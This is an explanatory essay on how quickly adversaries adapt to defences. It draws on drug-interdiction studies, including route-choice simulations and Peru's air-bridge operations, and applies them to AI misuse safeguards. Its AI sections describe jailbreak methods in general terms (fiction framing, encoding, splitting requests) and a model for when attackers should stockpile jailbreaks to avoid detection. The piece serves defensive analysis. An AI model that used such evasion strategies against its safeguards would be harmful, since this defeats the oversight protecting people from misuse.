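# How fast adversaries get around AI misuse safeguards: what the history of drug enforcement suggests

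## What is being timed, and why it is hard to time

After a local police force formed an undercover drug squad, arrests and convictions rose for 18 months. The rise ended once the dealers had divided their work among lieutenants, holders, runners and money men to shield themselves from prosecution. The police then needed almost two years to work out who did what in the new network and adjust their own operations.

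*Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Defense Department, attributes this story to unnamed police officials. It is an anecdote, but the pattern is common. Somebody deploys a new way of detecting or blocking misuse, and motivated adversaries look for a way around it. How long do they take to find one, and what determines how long it takes?

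Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models have a practical interest in how fast adversaries get around safeguards, because they try to stop people from using those models for fraud, hacking or weapons, and their defenses are new. Drug enforcement agencies have faced determined and well-paid adversaries for far longer, and they and their critics have left statistics, case histories and a few accidental experiments.

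A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop people misusing an AI system. A *workaround* is any change of method, route, material or tool that lets an adversary reach the same end despite a defense. The *adaptation lag* is the time from when a defense is deployed to when adversaries recover from it, and "recover" can mean several things.

### How drug interdiction works

*Interdiction* means detecting and stopping drugs in transit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-07.4*, the US military's manual for counterdrug work, divides the journey into three zones. People grow the crop or process the drug in the source zone, smugglers cross the transit zone, and domestic distribution begins in the arrival zone, which is in or next to the United States. *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the transit zone for South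 American cocaine at about six million square miles of the eastern Pacific and the Caribbean. A joint military task force in Florida detects and tracks suspect vessels there, then hands them over to the Coast Guard, which has police powers that the military lacks.

To capture a smuggler's boat or plane, officers must detect it, pick it out from innocent traffic, pursue it and board it. The chance of a capture is the product of the chances at each step. Reuter and colleagues cite a 1985 study for the Customs Service, which estimated that of all smuggling boats off southeast Florida, officers detected 19 percent and seized 5 percent. Officers caught about a quarter of the boats they detected (5/19 ≈ 0.26). At that rate, if they detected half of all boats, they would seize about 13 percent (0.50 × 0.26), which matches the study's estimate.

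The calculation assumes that the later steps keep pace, and identification was already a bottleneck. Only 4 percent of the vessels the Coast Guard boarded carried drugs, and only about 12 percent when it had prior intelligence. The calculation also assumes that smugglers keep using the same equipment, load sizes and evasive techniques. Reuter and colleagues objected that such models may work reasonably well in the short run but overestimate the benefit once smugglers adapt. The adaptation lag is the time smugglers take to adapt.

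The *interdiction rate* is the share of attempted shipments or flights that officers stop. Governments also try to stop production by restricting *precursors*, which here means the chemicals needed to make a drug, including those that do not end up in the final molecule.

### How AI misuse safeguards work

A company that builds an AI model can intervene at several points. During training, it can reward the model for declining harmful requests, so that the finished model refuses, for example, to explain how to make a nerve agent. A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets the model to help anyway, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction, encoding it or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A *universal jailbreak* works across many requests, so once one person finds it, others can use it for their own purposes.

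The company can add a *classifier*, a separate model that screens requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. A stricter setting stops more misuse but also turns away more legitimate users. Border agencies face the same trade-off. Reuter and colleagues noted a reluctance to inspect most traffic at ports of entry very strictly, because commerce has to keep moving.

Account monitoring works over a longer span. Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the people responsible, who may then open new accounts. The company can also release a capable model only to vetted customers, or not release it. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, so its maker cannot monitor its use or fix copies already released.

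To find out how well a safeguard holds, companies and outside groups use *red-teaming*, which means authorized attempts to defeat it.

### Four clocks

An invented case shows how much the answer depends on which interval is measured. On 1 March 2030 a customs service switches on a radar that covers the usual air route to a stretch of coast. On 9 March one pilot gets through by flying low behind a chain of islands. Word spreads slowly to other crews, and by 1 November most of them fly the same way. The drug's street price climbs over the summer of 2030 and is back at its February 2030 level on 1 June 2032. Customs closes the gap with a second radar on 9 September 2032.

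| Clock | Starts at | Stops when | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First workaround | Deployment | One adversary succeeds by a new method | 8 days |
| Spread | Deployment | Most adversaries use the new method | 8 months |
| Outcome | Deployment | Price, purity or volume of misuse returns to its old level | 2 years 3 months |
| Repair | First workaround | The defender closes the gap | 2 years 6 months |

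All of these readings are correct, so someone who says only how long smugglers took to "beat the radar" could mean eight days or more than two years.

Which clock matters depends on the harm. For most of the drug trade, it is the outcome clock, because one pilot's success barely changes the supply of a bulk commodity. If a single success would be a disaster, as with a weapon capable of mass killing, the first-workaround clock may be the only one that matters. Much confusion comes from comparing times measured on different clocks. Economists who time the recovery of methamphetamine prices after a 1995 action against chemical suppliers are using the outcome clock, while red-teamers who report the hours they needed to break an AI safeguard are using the first-workaround clock.

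In the police story, the dealers' new arrangement took about 18 months to spread, and repair took almost two years. The story doesn't include when a dealer first tried the arrangement or whether drug sales ever dipped.

Adversaries may also never get around a defense, which leaves no end point to time. *Drugs and drones*, Felbab-Brown's commentary on the Brookings Institution's website, describes crime and enforcement as a long exchange of adaptations but gives two cases in which the defense came out ahead. Anti-theft devices radically reduced car theft, and safe rooms aboard ships, together with intense naval patrols, did the same to piracy off Somalia.

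### Moving, changing method, giving up

Adversaries can respond to a new defense by moving the same activity elsewhere. As air patrols made direct flights from Colombia riskier in the 1980s, cocaine smugglers began to ship through Mexico. Reuter and colleagues add that processing chemicals had become harder to get in Colombia, which also made Mexico attractive, so the move was not due to the patrols alone.

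They can also keep the route and change the method. The average load on the marijuana vessels that the Coast Guard seized fell from about 10 tonnes in fiscal year 1978 to about 4.5 tonnes in 1985. With smaller loads, moving the same amount of marijuana took more boats, and a cutter needs as much time to catch a boat carrying 5 tonnes as one carrying 10. The new method need not be advanced. Felbab-Brown points to groups that responded to electronic surveillance by giving up their phones and sending couriers.

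Both responses are forms of *displacement*, a shift of the same activity to another place, route or method. Displacement often ends at a *fallback route* (or backstop), a more expensive or less convenient alternative that the defense does not affect. The fallback limits what the defense can achieve, because adversaries will switch to it once beating the defense becomes even more expensive or inconvenient. For marijuana in the 1980s, domestic production was a fallback, and it expanded as patrols made imports more expensive. Reuter and colleagues wrote that the government had provided "effective tariff protection for one industry: marijuana production."

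Adversaries may also give up. *Deterrence* means that they abandon attempts because of the risk, rather than being stopped in the act. The Coast Guard's *Encl (2) to COMDTINST 16010.8*, an attachment to an internal instruction, separates the two by using both a seizure rate and a "smuggler success rate." The seizure rate is the cocaine seized as a share of the cocaine shipped. The success rate is the cocaine that gets in as a share of all that smugglers would have moved without enforcement, so its denominator includes the loads they never sent. The idea is sound, but nobody can count those loads.

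Smugglers who are waiting out an operation can look for a while as if they have given up. Hat Trick II was an operation to blockade shipments off Colombia and in the Caribbean just after the autumn marijuana harvest, and smugglers appear to have kept their stock at home while it ran. Marijuana and cocaine both keep for six months with only moderate loss of quality.

All these responses look the same from a patrol boat on the old route, because each reduces traffic there. Those who do give up may also be the ones who mattered least, because enforcement, according to Felbab-Brown, has tended to remove the least competent traffickers and leave the most adaptable in business.

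### Counting what gets caught

The amount of drugs smuggled across the US border is not known precisely, according to *Illicit Drug Flows and Seizures in the United States* (2019), a Congressional Research Service briefing. Shipments that get through undetected aren't recorded, so officials rely on estimates, which can be circular. In the 1980s the Customs Service estimated how much cocaine travelled by each route largely from how much officers had seized there, assuming that the risk of interception was roughly the same on every route. If smugglers learned to avoid interception on one route, seizures there would fall and they would appear to have abandoned it.

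The Coast Guard's main measure in recent years has a similar flaw. It divides the cocaine the Coast Guard removes from noncommercial vessels by the "known flow" through the transit zone. Known flow includes only movements that some agency has detected or suspects, so cocaine moved by a method nobody has spotted is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. GAO found that the Coast Guard missed its target for this measure in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, although it lowered the target three times. Coast Guard officials told GAO that the measure does not capture their efforts well. They have added measures of how effectively they use their ships and aircraft, which may help with management but are no better for showing how fast smugglers adapt.

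Recorded activity also depends on how hard authorities look. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, the Coast Guard cut its ship and aircraft hours for drug interdiction by 62 percent, mostly to deal with migration by sea. A drop in seizures over those years would be poor evidence of a drop in smuggling. When the Coast Guard first reported large amounts of cocaine on vessels, in 1985, analysts believed that smugglers had moved to the sea, but they had to consider whether crews had instead begun to search differently.

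AI companies have the same problem. A stricter classifier blocks more requests even if misuse stays constant, and a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation in the logs. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer has no logs.

### Seizures and prices

*Sealing the Borders* shows how badly seizure figures can mislead about whether interdiction is working. Federal cocaine seizures rose from 1.7 tonnes in 1981 to 25 tonnes in 1985, and the estimated interdiction rate rose from 2–4 percent to 16–23 percent. But over the same years imports grew, and the price of a kilogram near the point of import fell from about $60,000 to $40,000.

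Reuter and colleagues explain the paradox by noting that seizures depend on the quantity shipped, the resources of the agencies, and the care that smugglers take. Cocaine had become cheaper at the source, so a lost load cost less to replace and smugglers had less reason to spend money on hiding their shipments. In an extreme hypothetical case, smugglers who sent a cheap drug on $100 unmanned boats could lose most of the boats and still prosper. At the other extreme, agencies with a perfect defense would seize nothing, because smugglers would be deterred from shipping anything.

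Marijuana seizures fell by half between 1981 and 1985, yet Reuter and colleagues concluded that interdiction had probably hurt the marijuana trade more, by pushing it toward Mexican and domestic supply. The evidence for this is weaker because import prices showed no clear trend. The drug was also getting stronger, so a higher price per kilogram may only have reflected better quality.

*Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (Reuter, 1988) sets out the case for judging interdiction by the gap between a drug's export price and its import price. Smugglers under pressure must ship more for each kilogram delivered, replace equipment, pay lawyers and, above all, pay crews more for the risk of prison. These costs raise the import price and are passed on through perhaps six sales before the drug reaches the user. For cocaine, the gap shrank from $40,900 a kilogram in 1983 to $33,750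 in 1985, which is hard to reconcile with interdiction becoming more effective. The decline does not prove that interdiction had no effect, since the gap might have shrunk further without it.

At a RAND project conference, officials from the interdiction agencies and some academics disputed the choice of price as a measure. They argued that prices varied too much, and that arrests at the border might create risks further down the chain that the import price would not reflect. Reuter and colleagues answered both points with Drug Enforcement Administration records, which showed a recognizable market price and hardly any domestic investigations that began with a border seizure. They conceded another objection, that price data arrive late and contain errors.

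Several things delay or obscure the effect of enforcement on drug prices. Smuggling accounts for only about 10 percent of what users pay for cocaine, so doubling smuggling costs would add about 10 percent to the street price, or 20 percent if each extra dollar of cost at the border adds two dollars at retail, as Reuter and colleagues allow. Reported prices also vary widely, and ranged from $25,000 to $37,000 for a kilogram within a single quarter of 1985. Dealers' inventories can also hide short interruptions in supply. US retail prices did not rise after the Hat Trick operations, which could mean either that the blockade failed or that dealers sold from inventory to get through it. Finally, dealers can dilute a gram instead of charging more for it, so a steady street price can conceal a real increase, or a real fall if purity is rising.

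Two decades later officials still lacked precise, current data. Seizures and disruptions of cocaine in the transit zone rose from 117 tonnes in 2000 to 196 tonnes in 2004, according to a summary, reprinted by Hawaii Reporter, of the November 2005 GAO report *Drug Control*. The official estimate of the 2004 flow toward the United States was 325 to 675 tonnes, a range that GAO called not useful for assessing the operations. The 196 tonnes could therefore have been anywhere from 29 to 60 percent of the traffic. The retail price had kept falling and purity had stayed relatively high, but the report's newest price figures came from the second quarter of 2003, so they could not show whether the record seizures of 2004 had hurt the trade.

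## Models of adversaries who adapt, learn or wait

These official figures are probably too imprecise to show how quickly smugglers responded. Analysts can also model how an adversary makes decisions and calculate what happens when a defense changes. The calculation shows which assumptions lead to a quick recovery and which to a slow one, but it isn't evidence of what smugglers actually did.

### Smugglers who choose among routes

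Crawford, Reuter and colleagues (1988), in *Simulation of Adaptive Response*, built a simulation called SOAR. Unlike smugglers in earlier models, those in SOAR shift between routes as the risks change. Five of the 11 routes are by air, five by sea and one by land. In the cocaine runs, smugglers send about 500 loads a year, each weighing 250 kilograms. At the start, officers catch 20 percent of loads sent by air, 23 percent by sea and 10 percent by land. The land route is safer but costs $120,000 to use, against $20,000 for an air route, and smugglers must split each load into five because one person can carry only about 50 kilograms over rough country.

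For every load, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It estimates the risk on each route from past successes and seizures. Recent events count for more, and one that is 90 days old has a tenth of the weight of a new one.
2. It turns that risk into an expected cost, made up of operating expenses, the likely loss of drugs and vehicle, and the extra pay that crews demand for the risk of prison. This pay rises with the square of the risk. An air crew gets $48,000 at a risk of 10 percent and $1.2 million at 50 percent.
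3. It picks a route at random, with odds inversely proportional to expected cost.
4. It draws at random whether officers seize the load, and adds the outcome to the history.

On these figures, an air shipment has an expected cost of roughly $0.6 million when the perceived risk is 20 percent and $2.3 million when it is 50 percent. Once smugglers notice the change, they use the riskier route a little over a quarter as often as an otherwise identical safer one.

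Crawford and colleagues then raised the risk to 50 percent on some of the air and sea routes. In the "fixed" runs the extra enforcement stayed on the same routes all year, and in the "random" runs it moved about every 40 days without warning.

| Routes raised to 50 percent risk | Rise in smugglers' costs | Cocaine seized (tonnes) | Share of arrivals by land | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
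| None | – | 32.5 | 8% | – |
| One, fixed | 1.3% | 33.5 | 8% | 0.6% |
| Two, fixed | 2.3% | 34.7 | 9% | 1.1% |
| One, random | 3.6% | 35.1 | 8% | 1.5% |
| Two, random | 12% | 41.5 | 12% | 4.9% |
| Three, random | 20% | 47.8 | 13% | 8.3% |
| Five, random | 38% | 58.3 | 19% | 14.6% |
| All ten | 70% | 78.2 | 28% | 25.5% |

The first four columns come from runs in which smugglers always land 127.75 tonnes. The last column comes from a further calculation in which higher costs raise the retail price and users buy less. Crawford and colleagues assumed in that calculation that a 1 percent rise in price cuts consumption by 2 percent. They thought this assumption was too favorable to enforcement, at least in the short run.

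Tougher enforcement on one or two known routes achieves almost nothing, because smugglers have nine or ten others. Even when the risk of interdiction is 50 percent on all ten air and sea routes, and seizures have more than doubled, consumption falls by only a quarter. One reason is that smugglers can fall back on the land route. Crawford and colleagues kept the risk there at 10 percent in every run because they expected smuggling through ports of entry and across remote parts of the Mexican border to remain possible whatever the military did. They also saw little point in testing risks above 50 percent on the other routes, because traffic would move to the land route.

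The other reason is that buying the drug makes up 85 percent of cocaine smugglers' costs at the start, so a large rise in the cost of crews and boats increases the total only modestly. The harshest run adds about $8,000 to the cost of a kilogram that sells wholesale for around $40,000. Marijuana costs only $10 a kilogram in the exporting country, so crew pay and other running costs make up most of what smugglers spend. The harshest run therefore raises marijuana smugglers' costs by 166 percent and cuts imports by 60 percent, although SOAR does not include domestic growers, who could make up the shortfall.

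### Why surprise helps, and what SOAR leaves out

Extra enforcement on two random routes raised costs about five times as much as on two fixed ones. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed routes were both air routes, while the random ones could be air or sea, but the mechanism is fairly clear. A smuggler's information keeps a tenth of its weight after 90 days, which means it loses half its weight about every 27 days. By the time smugglers have learned from several seizures to avoid a route, the patrols are about to leave it, and the smugglers keep avoiding it after it has become safe. Crawford and colleagues were careful not to recommend constant movement. Moving has costs that SOAR does not include, and the agencies would also have to conceal each move.

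Timing mattered even more in trial runs where smugglers always took the route that looked cheapest, because they reacted to new patrols after a delay predictable enough for officers to plan deployments around. In runs where past seizures hardly affected their choice, smugglers kept sailing into heavily patrolled waters. Crawford and colleagues rejected both extremes as unrealistic and chose the weighted lottery, which falls between them.

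SOAR therefore cannot be used to estimate how long smugglers take to adapt, because the speed of their learning is an input. The 90-day figure was chosen as a compromise rather than measured. All smugglers in the model also share the full history of every shipment, so they learn of a safer route at once, and they never invent a route beyond the eleven they are given. This means SOAR cannot inform the clocks for the first workaround or for its spread. Its useful result concerns how high the outcome clock's target is. When adversaries have a cheap enough fallback, they have little lasting damage to recover from. Crawford and colleagues expected later work to reproduce their finding that enforcement must be very strict to affect consumption much, but not their exact numbers.

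A journal article of the same name, *Simulation of Adaptive Response* (Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter, 1993), supports that expectation. It concluded that more interdiction would substantially reduce US cocaine consumption only in truly exceptional circumstances. It argued that simple estimates went wrong by ignoring the fallback, attributing all the costs of smuggling to interdiction, and ignoring diminishing returns as patrols cover a larger share of the routes. The 1988 study had described the rise in costs as almost a straight line, though its table shows returns diminishing slightly, from 38 percentage points for the first five routes to 32 for the other five.

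### Enforcement as a teacher

Smugglers in SOAR learn which routes to avoid but never become better at smuggling. In *The Interdictor's Lot*, a companion study for RAND, Cave and Reuter (1988) focused on smugglers' skill and tried to explain why cocaine prices were falling while seizures rose. They reasoned that enforcement raises everyone's costs but also gives smugglers something to learn. Those who stay in business find safe routes, dependable crews and officials who take bribes, and can then deliver more cheaply than a novice.

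The lessons also go out of date. Cave and Reuter measure experience as a weighted sum of past deliveries:

E = δq₁ + δ²q₂ + δ³q₃ + …

Here q₁ is the quantity delivered in the last period, q₂ the quantity in the period before that, and so on. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, sets how much experience carries over from one period to the next. Suppose a smuggler has delivered 100 kilograms in each of the last three periods. With δ at 0.9 the smuggler's experience is about 244, and with δ at 0.5 it is about 88. Costs fall with the logarithm of experience, so early experience lowers them the most.

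The choice of enforcement method therefore affects who learns. Patrols and other technical means mainly catch novices, because experienced smugglers know how to avoid these methods, and that knowledge lasts. Patrols may protect experienced smugglers' profits, because few novices stay in business long enough to become serious competitors. Detective work against established networks costs more for each kilogram seized, but experience offers less protection against it and may increase a smuggler's exposure. Cave and Reuter favored imprisoning experienced smugglers over seizing drugs, because drugs, unlike experience, are cheap to replace. They also favored unpredictable patrols, which lower δ.

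Their simulations compare six policies over ten periods. In a version with competing smugglers and a straight-line demand curve, the price falls from 0.63 to 0.32 (in arbitrary units) with no new policy, because smugglers gain experience. A policy that raises everyone's costs lifts the first price to 1.11, and it then falls to 0.68. That is still about twice what the price would have been without the policy, but an official who watched only the price would see a 39 percent decline and might conclude that smugglers had beaten the policy. This is a serious problem for the outcome clock, because the price may already have been falling before the policy began.

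By contrast, a policy aimed heavily at experienced smugglers has no effect on the first price, because nobody in the simulation has built up experience yet. The price reaches 1.05 by the fourth period, then swings between 0.81 and 0.94 as smugglers enter and leave the market. So enforcement can also take time to work, and someone evaluating this policy early would have dismissed it.

The ranking of the policies depends on the demand function. With linear demand, the best policies concentrated on experienced smugglers, while with a curved demand function it worked better to discourage novices. The computer version also covers only smugglers who ignore the future, and its periods have no fixed length in months. It leaves out information sharing between smugglers, whereas in SOAR smugglers share everything instantly. Real smugglers presumably fall somewhere between, and neither model helps to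 determine where.

### Traffickers on a map

The routes in SOAR don't correspond to real places. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) presents NarcoLogic, a simulation set in Central America in the years up to 2014. NarcoLogic is an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers who each follow simple rules and whose interactions produce the larger pattern.

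In the model, two rival trafficking organizations decide which transit sites to use. At each site, a local group buys cocaine from suppliers and divides it among buyers farther along the route, weighing profit against risk. A single enforcement agency chooses which stretches of route to police, up to about 125 a month in the standard setting. A kilogram is worth $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 with every kilometer north. Long direct trips leave fewer middlemen to share the profit, but the risk of seizure grows with distance.

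Each month the organizations activate sites, shipments move, and the agency seizes everything that travels on a policed stretch. Both sides then adjust. The agency returns to places where it made large seizures until the seizures there shrink. An organization whose losses exceed its tolerance opens new sites, and it opens more when the excess is larger. If its losses are lower, it drops its riskiest sites to save money. Traffickers' memories can also fade, as in SOAR, but at the baseline setting a seizure from years ago counts as much as one from last month.

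Traffickers in the simulation begin with the direct trips to Guatemala and Honduras. As seizures mount, they turn to shorter, less profitable trips, and the trade moves south, reaching Panama in about 2006 to 2008. Magliocca and colleagues describe traffic as first expanding into a new area through one or a few sites (the "balloon effect"), then scattering among many small ones when enforcement follows (the "cockroach effect").

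The researchers checked these results against the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, the US government's event-by-event estimates of cocaine movements. NarcoLogic reproduced the southward shift, and its volumes broadly resembled the database's in seven of the eight areas compared, all but Petén in northern Guatemala. A version without the two coordinating organizations matched the data less well, because local groups kept to locally profitable routes and never opened up remote areas such as Gracias a Dios in Honduras.

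More enforcement capacity led to larger seizures by weight and smaller deliveries. It did not significantly raise the total value seized compared with the standard setting, and it did not reduce the number of active sites. Magliocca and colleagues concluded that trafficking is as widespread as it is *because of* interdiction, and that more interdiction will spread it further.

That claim is stronger than the simulation supports. Organizations in NarcoLogic open new sites when their losses exceed a threshold, so the link from enforcement to spread is built into the model. The match with the database shows that this rule is enough to produce the observed pattern, but rising supply or political change might produce it too. The match is also not a fully independent test, because Magliocca and colleagues used several of the same areas to tune the model, and the database covers only movements some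 agency knew about. Finding that extra patrols failed to reduce the number of sites also does not show that they increased it.

NarcoLogic also does not model deterrence. The total quantity of cocaine entering the region is an input that grows over time, so traffickers can reroute it but cannot decide to send less. Smugglers in SOAR's main runs also keep shipping at any level of risk, although later studies of smuggling flights from Peru suggested that pilots gave up once the risk passed a threshold.

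### Adversaries who wait

Smugglers in these models use a better method as soon as they find it. The farsighted ones in Cave and Reuter's theory even work at a loss for a while to gain experience. Someone with a new jailbreak may have a reason to save it for later, because each use gives the AI company a chance to notice and block it, and next year's model may be far more useful to a criminal than this year's.

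*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay on the newsletter platform Substack, puts this choice into a deliberately simple model. A jailbreak that an attacker holds back for D months still works with probability 2^(−D/h), where h is its half-life in months. Meanwhile the value of a working jailbreak grows as 1 + D/t, where t is the time in which AI capabilities double. Waiting one doubling time makes it worth twice as much, two doubling times three times as much, and so on. The expected value of waiting D months is the product:

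U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

The best moment comes when the proportional gain from waiting one more day, 1/(t + D), no longer exceeds the proportional loss, (ln 2)/h. This happens at D = h/ln 2 − t, or at D = 0 if that value is negative.

For t the essay's author uses 4.3 months, a figure taken from the evaluation group METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. The results then depend on the half-life:

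| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | None | 100% | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

If attackers behave this way, the attacks that companies observe are weaker than the attacks people could already make. The first workaround would already exist, but the company would not know about it and could not begin a repair. The essay's author adds that many skilled people have not tried to break AI safeguards at all, because current models are not useful enough to them, and that they too would start only when better models appeared.

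The formula overstates the case for waiting, at least for short half-lives. With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits accepts a 40 percent chance of ending up with nothing for an expected gain of about a fifth. Mild impatience removes most of that gain. If the attacker values money 5 percent less for each month of delay, the best wait drops from 4.4 months to 1.7. The formula also treats use as all or nothing, but an attacker might use a jailbreak quietly on a few valuable targets now and still keep it for later.

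The result depends heavily on how the value grows, as the author acknowledges. Suppose it doubled each time capability doubled, instead of rising by a fixed amount. The attacker should then use the jailbreak at once if h is shorter than t and otherwise wait forever, which is an absurd prediction. Alternatively, the value might level off. METR's measure also does not track criminal profit, and if open-weight models offer an improving fallback, the advantage of breaking into a restricted model may not grow at all.

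The author also assumes that companies strengthen their safeguards after discovering attacks, which has some support. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers still broke every system. There is less support for the assumption that attackers plan ahead. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example.

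People do stockpile software flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, is the essay's source for a median life of about five years, the 60-month row in the table. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to the key findings quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau. Other people seldom find the same flaw. According to CyberScoop's account of the study, they had found 0.87 percent of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years.

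These figures are less certain than they look. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* pointed out that the RAND researchers did not say who supplied their data, and that more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public, so nobody could know how long those would last. The think tank BASIC objected that the study counted from a flaw's "birth" rather than from when someone could use it, and that some dates relied on people's memories. It also considered the 5.7 percent rate too low.

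Jailbreaks probably don't last as long as zero-days. Somebody usually has to find a software flaw before it can be fixed, but an AI company may break jailbreaks it has never seen when it retrains its model or replaces a classifier. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also examine how people use it, whereas an attacker uses a zero-day on the victim's machine. However, the essay's author notes that very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models, so a new release does not always break existing jailbreaks. The essay does not measure the half-life of jailbreaks, and the best wait ranges from nothing to almost seven years depending on that half-life.

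## Statistics on interdiction operations in the 1990s

The 1990s gave researchers a chance to measure how quickly smugglers learn, rather than choose a rate for a model, because the United States repeatedly gave and withdrew radar support for air patrols in South America while several agencies kept monthly records of flights, interceptions and prices. Two groups used such records to estimate the effects of enforcement. Both found that some operations raised the US price of cocaine for several months, but they disagree about which ones, and the reason prices fell again is still disputed.

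### The air bridge from Peru

In the early 1990s Peru grew more coca than any other country, but most of the laboratories that made cocaine were in Colombia. Peruvian farmers processed the leaves into coca base, an intermediate product, which hired pilots flew north in small planes. At the peak, about 60 flights a month carried 80 percent of the coca bound for US users. *Deterrence Effects and Peru's Force-Down/Shoot-Down Policy* (Anthony, Crane and Hanson, 2000) examines a decade of attempts to cut this "air bridge." All three worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that advises the US Defense Department.

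Under Support Justice III, an operation that reached Peru in late 1991, US radar crews located suspect planes and Peruvian fighters intercepted them. Drug pilots' fees doubled, to as much as $40,000 a load, and the price farmers got for coca base fell. The drug pilots began to fly lower, at night and in groups, and to use remote airstrips. The operation ended in April 1992, days after Peruvian fighters fired on a US military transport and killed a crew member.

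Its successor, Support Justice IV, ran in Peru from January 1993 to May 1994 under tight limits on opening fire. Smugglers kept flying but changed their routes. Until mid-1993, most planes left from central or northern Peru. By the end of the year, smugglers were sending small amounts of base to the far southeast by air taxi and other means, combining them into loads of about 1,000 kilograms, and flying those out in larger planes, often through Brazil. The new route took between six months and a year on the spread clock.

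On 1 May 1994 the United States stopped sharing radar data with Peru and Colombia, because its lawyers feared liability if either country used the data to shoot down civilian planes. Smugglers had been flying indirect routes in the early evening and spending 10 to 12 minutes on the ground. They soon began flying by day, taking more direct routes and staying on the ground for 20 to 25 minutes, and in one area they sometimes left planes overnight. US embassy staff also reported smaller loads, but the flight records that Anthony and colleagues verified show larger ones.

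Radar support for Peru resumed in March 1995 after a ten-month halt. Under a new policy, Peruvian fighters could shoot down a suspect plane that ignored signals to land and then warning shots. Peru had only two fighters for the task, but they intercepted at least eight planes in the first month. Recorded flights fell from 55 in February to 5 in April.

From March to November, according to Anthony and colleagues, the air force intercepted an average of 13 percent of flights and deterred another 64 percent. The 13 percent seems to be a share of the flights that took off, not of all the flights needed to carry the crop. If about 26 of every 100 needed flights took off, fighters stopped three or four of them and about 23 got through. Interception and deterrence together would then have stopped 77 flights, and the 64 percent seems to come from subtracting 13 from 77. On this reading, the policy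 deterred about 74 of every 100 needed flights.

Colombian buyers could no longer collect the coca base, so it piled up in Peru. Within four months its price had fallen by 75 percent, from about three times the cost of production to two-thirds of that cost. About five months after the policy began, the US street price of cocaine rose by 40 percent and stayed up for several months.

### The deterrence threshold

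Why would pilots quit when fighters stopped so few of them? Anthony and colleagues propose a *deterrence threshold*, a level of risk below which smugglers ignore the danger and above which they give up in growing numbers. They derived a formula from interviews that a Customs Service contractor had conducted with 112 imprisoned smugglers. If r is the risk of interception and r₀ is the threshold, the share of smugglers still willing to try is:

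W = (r / r₀)^(−1.03) when r is above r₀, and W = 1 otherwise

Because the exponent is close to −1, doubling the risk roughly halves the number of willing smugglers. The share of traffic thwarted, by interception or deterrence, is 1 − (1 − r) × W, where r is the risk of interception and W is the share of smugglers still willing to take it.

The threshold depends on the penalty and on who bears it. The prisoners said they would accept losing about 31 percent of their loads if they owned the drugs but did not carry them. For someone who expects to go to prison, the fitted threshold is between 2 and 5 percent. For pilots who might be shot down, the best fit to the Peruvian data is 1.2 percent, plus or minus half a percentage point. Anthony and colleagues advise planners to aim for about 3 percent to allow for the uncertainty. This is a percentage of all the flights that would take place without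 deterrence, not of the few that still take place.

The risk to each pilot depends on the number of flights as well as the number of planes caught. Suppose that the trade needs 60 flights a month, that pilots start to quit when the risk of being caught exceeds 3 percent, and that fighters always catch two planes a month. Two planes are 3.3 percent of 60, so a few pilots quit and 54 flights remain. Two planes are 3.7 percent of 54, so more pilots quit, and the number of flights falls to 48, then 43, and keeps falling. If the fighters catch only one plane a month, nobody quits. If the number they catch falls in proportion to traffic, the risk to each pilot stays constant and traffic settles at a lower level instead of collapsing.

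Higher pay did not make up for the added risk. Pilots charged less than $20,000 to fly a 500-kilogram load when nobody opposed them, about $60,000 during Support Justice IV, and $200,000 or more after the shoot-down policy began. At $200,000, the pilot's fee was about $400 a kilogram, comparable to the price of the base itself. In the prison interviews, even a tenfold raise kept only a third of smugglers in business once the risk had tripled.

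The evidence for the formula is weaker than its close fit suggests. The lowest risk that interviewers offered the prisoners was one in ten, so thresholds of 2 or 3 percent are extrapolations. The apparent support from the Peruvian data is also weak, because Peru's air force intercepted roughly the same number of planes each month whenever it had radar support, so the calculated risk of interception doubled when traffic halved. The data would have followed much the same curve if pilots had stopped flying for reasons unrelated to that risk.

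Two comparisons are better evidence that the pilots feared being shot down. During Support Justice IV, fighters intercepted a large enough share of flights to cross the later threshold, but they seldom fired, and traffic continued. Then in December 1995 the United States briefly suspended its radar support. Observers recorded 22 flights that month, after six or fewer in each of the previous three. Better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, since the radar was off. The rise also suggests that smugglers had kept the means to fly and noticed within weeks that the danger had passed.

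### What recovered

Smugglers also moved base by river, or in short flights through Brazil, which had no radar to track them. A common route was a day's journey by water to Iquitos and then on to the Colombian border. These fallback routes cost more. In October 1996 a kilogram of base sold for about $300 in the Huallaga Valley, Peru's main growing area, and for $1,000 at the border. By 1999, US embassy staff believed that some smugglers were also filing ordinary flight plans, knowing that Peru could not inspect most private planes.

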